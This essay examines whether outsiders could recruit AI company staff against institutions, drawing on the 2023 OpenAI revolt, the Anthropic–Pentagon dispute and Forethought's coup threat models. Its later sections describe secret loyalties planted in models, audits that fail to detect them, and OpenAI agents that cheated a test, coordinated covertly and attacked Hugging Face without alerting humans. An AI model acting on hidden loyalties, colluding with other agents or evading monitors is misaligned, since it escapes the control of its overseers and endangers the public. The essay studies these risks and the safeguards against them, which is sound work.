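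OpenAI's staff revolted over the weekend. At one point on Monday, more than 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the board, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. By the end of the day 747 had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to leave unless the existing directors appointed two new independent directors, reinstated Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, and then all resigned. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the letter's claim that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone.

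Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had made that commitment on Sunday. Without it, the directors could reasonably have doubted that hundreds of people would give up their salaries at once. They were at first prepared to test whether staff would leave even with the commitment in place. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk, according to Courthouse News. Investors were also looking for legal ways to force the board to back down.

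On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. In messages to employees, Altman and Bret Taylor announced a new board of Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, with a non-voting observer from Microsoft. The staff got most of what they asked for, although D'Angelo had been on the board that dismissed Altman.

Microsoft had less say over the new directors than it wanted. GeekWire describes a text thread in which Nadella, two colleagues and Altman discussed candidates, and Microsoft's chief technology officer gave one candidate a "strong, strong no." According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people, but OpenAI initially chose none of Microsoft's preferred candidates.

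Some of the 747 people who signed may have had reasons other than trust in Altman. Sutskever, who had written the report against him, testified in May 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Similarly, Singh's Ghanaian officers joined the side they expected to win, whatever they thought of it. Some employees also had money at stake. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* notes that the dismissal coincided with a tender offer, which lets employees sell their shares.

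Altman's dismissal and the employees' revolt both appear to have been lawful. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and found, according to OpenAI's summary, that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Employees were free to threaten to resign, and Microsoft to offer them jobs.

The review also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. This is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's report, which accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI. The review was for a committee of the board that took over after the crisis, so it was not fully independent. The witnesses at the trial had their own interests to protect, and the jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

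This is the clearest case of AI employees forcing an institution to reverse a decision, and they did it to restore a chief executive over the objections of the directors who supervised him. Former director Helen Toner testified that the board dismissed him partly because he resisted its oversight. Outsiders therefore can't assume that employees will help them restrain a company's leaders.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

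In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". On 26 February employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. They called on the two companies to "put aside their differences and stand together", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

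The letter began with about 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, according to The Decoder, which also reports that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. An outside coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft soon urged those companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

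On 27 February Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, and within hours OpenAI signed its own deal. OpenAI seemed to have accepted terms Anthropic had rejected, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). Google also agreed to supply models for classified systems, and by 1 May the Pentagon had similar agreements with xAI and six other companies, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

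The letter eventually had nearly 900 signatures, but it did not keep either company from working with the Pentagon. Whether it won any limits on how the military uses the models depends on the contracts. OpenAI wanted to keep its models in the cloud and have researchers with security clearances monitor their use, which would have met some of the staff's concerns.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". One senior resignation harms a company far less than losing 747 people would, and no outside company had offered to hire everyone who left.

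Google's staff had been more successful in 2018, when their objections helped persuade the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage. But Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. Even if employees stop their own company from doing something for the government, another company may do it.

The government also punished Anthropic by directing federal agencies to stop using its technology and designating it a supply-chain risk, which could keep government contractors from using its products. The government had previously applied this label only to foreign companies. Anthropic sued in March, and within hours more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed an amicus brief supporting the company. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that the designation would damage American competitiveness.

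The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the government made under two different laws. In August 2026 a California court called one version "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). At the end of September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked that court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

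Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court found it enough for the designation that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version after deployment. By the court's reasoning, a developer's access can make it a security risk without any finding of malice. An individual employee with the same access could raise a similar worry.

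People disagree about whether Anthropic was defying a legitimate institution. Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Anthropic's supporters could answer that a supplier is free to decline a contract, and that the company took its complaint to court. The employees also stayed within the law. They asked their managers and a judge to act, and none of their appeals called for tampering with a model the military was using.

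### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest of these petitions, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. It argued that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not yet exist.

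An early version of the statement listed 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, and by 2 August Willison put the number at 1,324. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Outside groups thus helped mobilize AI insiders for a political cause, but they did so openly, and the request was for government action.

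Company leaders also helped. Altman said that OpenAI had worked on the petition's language and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic gave CNN supportive statements (Gold, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

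John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed the statement, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". This resembles the public signal that Casper and Tyson describe, because engineers who had worried privately could now see that people at rival companies shared their concern.

But the signatures are weak evidence of what employees would do if their managers objected, because signing carried little risk at a company whose leaders had signed or helped write the text. Tamarod's crowds raised a similar doubt because Egypt's police had helped the movement.

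The signatories also disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. A politician could cite both as supporters of developing the tools, but only Gao clearly supported using them.

### Protesters outside the laboratories

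Activists who don't work in the industry have protested at company offices. VentureBeat describes a demonstration outside OpenAI by two groups, Pause AI and No AGI, against military work and the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). Pause AI would accept such a system if developers could make it safe, while No AGI opposes it altogether. One speaker complained that Altman had boasted the board could fire him, but then it couldn't, and doubted that OpenAI's policy on military use would restrain the company any better.

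The protesters outside OpenAI complained about how the company governed itself. Their message also reached employees and gave them a reason to distrust their employer, but the protesters didn't ask them to do anything in particular. The unions and nonprofits made more specific requests, but addressed them to company leaders and the government.

An attack on Altman in 2026 brought new scrutiny to Pause AI and another group, Stop AI. According to Fortune (2026), the suspect had been active on a public Discord server, but Pause AI US said that he had never held an official role and that it vetted volunteers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who follows both groups, accepted that Pause AI's Holly Elmore had never advocated violence, but thought her warnings of human extinction raised the stakes. A violent outsider is a different problem from an employee whom a movement persuades to misuse his access.

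None of the appeals described here asked employees to leak, sabotage or seize anything. That is weak evidence about secret approaches, which may leave no public record.

Any search for approaches to AI company staff should separate espionage from political recruitment. A foreign agent who pays an engineer for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, wants a copy of the technology, while a political recruiter wants the engineer to use his access against his company or a government. Money may be enough to get the weights, but a political recruiter will often also have to convince the engineer that the act is right and that other people will support it.

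## Could outsiders bring AI insiders to act against institutions?

None of the public appeals to AI company staff described so far asked them to break the law, so there is no record of how staff would respond to one that did. Any answer has to be an inference from how soldiers have behaved, what AI employees have done lawfully, and what future AI systems might let a few people do. The answer also depends on how outsiders try to influence staff and which institution they want staff to defy.

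### What outsiders could do, and to whom

A crowd outside a company's offices, or a petition with a thousand names, could show each employee that colleagues are likely to act too. A faction could approach a few people with the right access and offer them money, jobs or legal help. A party, court or movement could afterwards endorse what insiders did, so that officials, customers and other employees accept it.

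These roles suit different acts. A mass resignation needs many people, so each employee wants evidence that others will join, and a crowd can provide it. Secretly altering a model may need only two or three people. A crowd wouldn't help them much and might alert the company's security staff. Nobody can endorse a secret act before learning of it, so legitimation matters most when insiders act openly or plan to reveal what they did.

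The targets differ too:

| Target | What insiders might do | How the act would usually count |
|---|---|---|
| A company's board | Threaten to resign unless it reverses a decision | Lawful pressure, as at OpenAI in 2023 |
| A regulator | Hide test results, or release a model without a required approval | Illegal, but not a coup, because the government stays in office |
| An elected government | Sabotage a service it relies on, or help a leader stay in office illegally | Sabotage by employees alone is a crime but not a coup; helping the leader is taking part in a self-coup |

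An elected government has a claim to obedience that a company's board lacks, because voters chose it. Employees who would defy their board might therefore refuse to defy a government. They might also defy one institution to protect another, for example by giving a regulator documents that their board wanted to hide.

### How AI could shrink a conspiracy

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of how AI could help someone seize power. It concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Systems available in April 2025 were far less capable. The paper describes three risk factors, each of which reduces the number of people a plotter has to win over.

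The first is AI that is openly loyal to the leader of an institution. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. A head of state who replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only him would no longer face that risk. He might not have to hide this, because he could argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief. In a crisis, the government might deploy such robots before anyone had settled what they should do if his orders were illegal.

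Secret loyalties are the second risk factor. A chief executive could tell his company's AI systems to make the next models they develop loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty to the next. If the armed forces used AI descended from these models, the officers who bought it would be helping him without knowing it.

The third is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Rising costs could leave only one or two developers at the frontier, and a few executives or officials inside them might keep the best systems for themselves. They could then use AI for planning, hacking and weapons design that would otherwise take large teams of experts.

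| Risk factor | People a plotter might no longer need to recruit |
|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | Soldiers and civil servants who carry out orders |
| Secret loyalties | Officers and officials who control the systems on paper |
| Exclusive access | Strategists, hackers and weapons engineers |

Suppose, for illustration, that each person a plotter approaches has a 5% chance of reporting him, whatever the others do. A plot that needs 50 people then has about an 8% chance of staying secret (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). The chance is about 60% for a plot that needs ten people and 86% for one that needs three.

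In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that a plotter could need only 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. He based this on Singh's argument that a small part of an army can win if the rest believes the outcome is settled.

AI could also create the belief that a coup has broad support. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for advice, and plotters hack it to tell them all this at the same time. The plotters Singh studied had to capture a radio station to make such a claim, and listeners knew who controlled the station. Officers might be slower to doubt an AI system they used every day.

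### Reasons to compare engineers with officers

A faction that wants to misuse a model or disrupt an AI service needs insiders, much as a politician without troops needs officers. Some insiders might be willing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievances, "misguided ideological motivations" and work for foreign adversaries among the reasons an insider might act against a company. It adds that even leading developers have admitted they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with foreign intelligence services. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with models, rates threats from insiders as "moderately likely".

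AI employees also face the same coordination problem as military officers. An engineer who refuses an instruction on his own may lose his job, but the company can't easily dismiss most of its technical staff. The revolt at OpenAI succeeded partly because employees could see how many others had signed the letter and knew that Microsoft would hire them. An outside movement could try to create the same conditions by publishing a list of names and promising work or legal support.

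A movement might copy Akram al-Hawrani, who placed supporters in Syria's military academy years before he needed them. Its members could take jobs at AI companies and wait. This is speculation, but the tactic would be hard to prevent because people with strong views about AI have ordinary reasons to work at these companies.

There may be few useful recruits. Davidson told AXRP that the staff best placed to insert a secret loyalty would be those who run the last stages of training, which shape a model's goals and personality, ideally working with the people who test for hidden goals. He added that neither he nor his interviewer knew exactly how the companies organize this work.

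### Reasons to doubt the comparison

AI staff command no troops, and somebody else may control their building, electricity and passwords. Davidson couldn't think of a weapons manufacturer that had ever staged a coup with its own products. He said this was because weapons need soldiers to use them, and because countries buy from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire together. He thinks autonomous weapons could remove the first obstacle and a single dominant AI developer could remove the second.

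Until then, competition limits what insiders can achieve. If one company's staff withhold a service, another company may supply it, as Amazon and Microsoft did after Google gave up Project Maven. An army rarely has a rival that can replace it within a week. But competition mainly limits the effect of refusal. Sabotage or a secret loyalty in one widely used system could still do harm even if a competitor's system had neither.

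Hiding a loyalty is also difficult. Davidson pointed out that colleagues might test the model unexpectedly, training records might survive, and someone might discover the loyalty years later with better methods. Even if the loyalty stayed hidden, the original model would have to ensure that its secret master could control enough of the hundreds of specialized AI systems that armed forces would probably use. A president who openly demands loyal AI avoids most of these problems.

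Forethought therefore considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters. It treats senior employees and foreign adversaries as possible sources of secret loyalties but focuses more on executives, who have more power and face fewer checks. *AI Integrity* similarly warns that a sudden leap in capabilities could expose executives to "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to subvert their own systems. An outside faction would do better to recruit a chief executive than an engineer, much as coup plotters prefer generals to captains, although the chief executive might already have his own plans.

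The comparison with protest weakens further if AI replaces human cooperation. Besides showing officers that a government is weak, protesters can refuse to work for whoever takes over, as the strikers who defeated the Kapp coup did. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so many people were dissatisfied with how it ran the country. If AI systems can do the paperwork, run the power stations and police the streets, a general strike would be much less effective. Plotters would then have less reason to seek public approval before or after the coup.

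Approval would probably remain useful to them for some time. Davidson expects even a president with a robot army would try to look legitimate and use no more force than he had to. The transition could also be slow, and people can refuse to cooperate for as long as they run the power stations and train the models.

The comparison therefore seems most apt when AI matters enough that a developer's staff could affect a political crisis, but the developer still needs them. Before then, the staff have little to offer a political faction, and afterward their employer can ignore them. The comparison also fits collective refusal better than seizure of power, because AI employees have already forced a company to reverse a decision, but there is no comparable example of them taking over a government. Davidson guessed that the United States had about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup, but called the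 number "very made up", and it covers coups of any kind, not only those in which outsiders recruit AI staff.

### A disputed election

Suppose a president and a challenger both claim to have won an election, and the courts have not yet ruled. The government uses one developer's AI system for much of its administrative work. The president's supporters ask the developer's staff to keep the service running and remove a limit on how officials may use it. The challenger's supporters ask the staff to suspend the service until the dispute is settled.

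The staff have no formal authority over either request. The contract sets out what the government may do with the system, the chief executive decides whether to propose changes, and the board can overrule or dismiss him. A court can order the company to honor the contract or stop breaking the law. The government can threaten to stop doing business with the company or punish it in other ways. The staff still have power because engineers have to carry out the decision, and they can refuse to remove the limit or threaten to resign. If AI systems do the engineering, the staff lose much of that power.

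The four explanations of military coups suggest different answers to what the staff would do. These predictions are inferences, since the explanations were developed for soldiers:

| Explanation | What would move the staff | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Protest as a signal | Public evidence that colleagues will act | Little happens until a large protest or open letter, then many act together |
| Recruitment by a faction | Offers to particular people | A few people with the right access act, whatever the size of the crowds |
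| Insiders' own reasons | Contracts, careers, share values and rivalries inside the company | The company does what suits its leaders or staff and cites the public appeals afterward |
| A popular mandate | A clear result that the loser refuses to accept | Refusing to help the loser wins wide acceptance; acting before the result is clear does not |

If both candidates can fill the streets no matter who won, employees can learn almost nothing about the result from the crowds. They could still learn which side their colleagues favor, but the staff might be as divided as the country.

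The popular-mandate view has the same difficulty. Soldiers who remove a dictator can argue that citizens had no vote, but here citizens have voted and the dispute is over the result. Until a court or electoral authority rules, a developer that picks a winner is substituting its own judgment for theirs. If the ruling goes against the president and he stays anyway, refusing to help him becomes much easier to defend, as it was for Senegal's army in 2012.

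Before a ruling, the most defensible course would probably be to keep the existing service running and give neither side new powers. This isn't wholly neutral, because the president controls the offices that use the service. But suspending it would also favor one side, and might stop pensions or hospital payments that have nothing to do with the election.

If the staff suspended the service on their own, military officers could cite the resulting paralysis as a reason to step in, as Thai officers did in 2014. If the president had lost the election and the staff knowingly gave him the extra powers he needed to stay in office, they would be helping with a self-coup.

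A government that had automated most of its work would face this choice earlier. Davidson told AXRP that replacing officials and soldiers with AI implicitly settles whom the AI will support in a constitutional crisis. Whoever wrote the AI's rules would have made that decision, perhaps years before the election and without knowing who the candidates would be. Outsiders would then have more reason to lobby the people who write the rules than to recruit engineers during the crisis.

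### AI agents as insiders

AI insiders are people, but AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) can have the same access to a company's computers, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) classes them with disloyal staff. The hacking incident that preceded the "Pacing the Frontier" petition suggests that agents can recruit one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed work on. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026)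 quotes one agent's reasoning as "We should obey collective". METR found no evidence that any agent tried to warn a human, according to an unsigned explainer, *The Hugging Face Incident*. But the agents began by trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI said that no human had directed their dangerous actions, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The incident therefore shows that agents can draw other agents into forbidden work, but it doesn't show that a political faction could do the same. The investigators also relied heavily on one of the models involved to read the records, and weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. If outsiders could recruit agents, they might do it by getting messages in front of them, and the risk of losing a salary or going to prison wouldn't obviously deter an agent from agreeing.

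### Safeguards and their costs

Most of the safeguards Forethought proposes would make it harder for executives to seize power and for outsiders to recruit insiders. Many could also be used against people with legitimate objections.

#### Rules that bind executives

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. The rules should apply to executives as well as junior staff, because a chief executive may otherwise demand a version of the model without safeguards.

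Such rules would also bind people who break the law for good reasons. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson accepted that a simple rule to follow the law might lock in too much. Law-abiding AI would be very useful to a government that has passed repressive laws, and people resisting that government would get no help from the AI.

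The law is also least clear in a constitutional crisis, and Forethought sees a danger in each way an AI could handle this. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that person has too much power. If it always defers to a committee or court, the committee could stage the coup. If it interprets the rules itself, someone may exploit a loophole. Forethought mainly recommends testing the rules beforehand on as many strange and controversial cases as possible.

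#### Shared authority

Developers can also require several people to approve any important change to a model. As an invented example, suppose any of 99 engineers could make such a change alone, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to do it for an outside cause. The chance that at least one is willing is about 63%. If the engineers instead work in three teams of 33 and the change needs approval from someone on each team, the chance that every team has a willing member is about 2%.

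That protection depends on the engineers deciding independently. If a popular movement raised the chance that each engineer was willing to 5%, the chance that every team had a willing member would rise to about 54%. The movement would still have to find these people without anyone reporting it. Even so, shared authority appears to work much better against a faction that recruits individuals than against a cause that has won over much of the staff.

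Approval rules can obstruct conscientious employees as well. An engineer who wants to switch off a system that officials are using illegally may need the same signatures as a saboteur. Davidson also suggests keeping the people who train a model away from the tests for hidden loyalties, so that they can't teach it to pass. But fewer employees would then see enough of the company's work to realize something was wrong.

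#### Audits for secret loyalties

An audit for secret loyalties looks for goals that someone has hidden in a model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports tests on models of three sizes that researchers had made loyal to someone. Auditors who could only question a model and read its answers rarely found the loyalty. They did better when they knew whom the model was meant to serve, but detection stayed low. Checking the training data for planted examples worked reliably, which supports Forethought's view that auditors need to see a model's data and inner workings.

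Researchers had built these loyalties for a test, so the results don't show how well a determined chief executive could hide one. Davidson suggests that developers also deposit copies of their models somewhere secure. Auditors could examine them years later with better methods, which would make a secret loyalty riskier to attempt.

Auditors also have to decide what counts as disloyal. A government might describe a model's refusal to help with mass surveillance as a hidden political agenda and order the developer to remove it. The records that auditors need could show managers which employees had raised objections or run tests nobody had asked for. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies give details of their defenses against insiders mainly to regulators, in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit those details. This confidentiality is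 sensible, but it makes it harder for employees and the public to tell whether the company is monitoring saboteurs or critics.

#### Access for several parties

If several groups have access to powerful AI, no single group can use it unopposed. Forethought proposes sharing most planning and strategy capabilities widely, but restricting military capabilities and having several government bodies oversee them. It also wants armed forces to buy AI from more than one developer. Davidson imagines a robot that one company's system controls and another company's can shut down.

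Someone has to choose which groups get access. Forethought's suggestions include legislators from all major parties, auditors, academics and civil society groups, but a new party or an unpopular movement could easily be left out and fall further behind its opponents. Having several suppliers also makes principled refusal less effective. If a government can switch developers quickly, it can ignore both a company trying to blackmail it and one whose staff refuse to help it break the law.

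#### Lawful ways to object

Employees who can report wrongdoing safely have less reason to leak or sabotage. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. Davidson wants employees to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and to insist on evidence that nobody could insert a secret loyalty into a model without their noticing. He is much more wary of an employee who secretly alters a model to stop it from helping with a coup, because this is so similar to inserting a secret loyalty. He thinks companies should treat all such tampering as taboo.

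A reporting channel can also limit dissent. A company may tell employees that any public criticism is disloyal because they have an official way to complain. Complaints may also go to an official who is part of the problem. In the disputed election, an employee who told a federal agency about the president's request might be telling the president's own appointees. Channels that also lead to a court, the legislature and an independent auditor would reduce that risk.

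As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be left to report anything. Forethought suggests setting up AI systems to alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. The same alerts could expose an opposition party planning a lawful general strike if the system wrongly flagged the strike as a coup plot, or if the people who configured it wanted to know about strikes.
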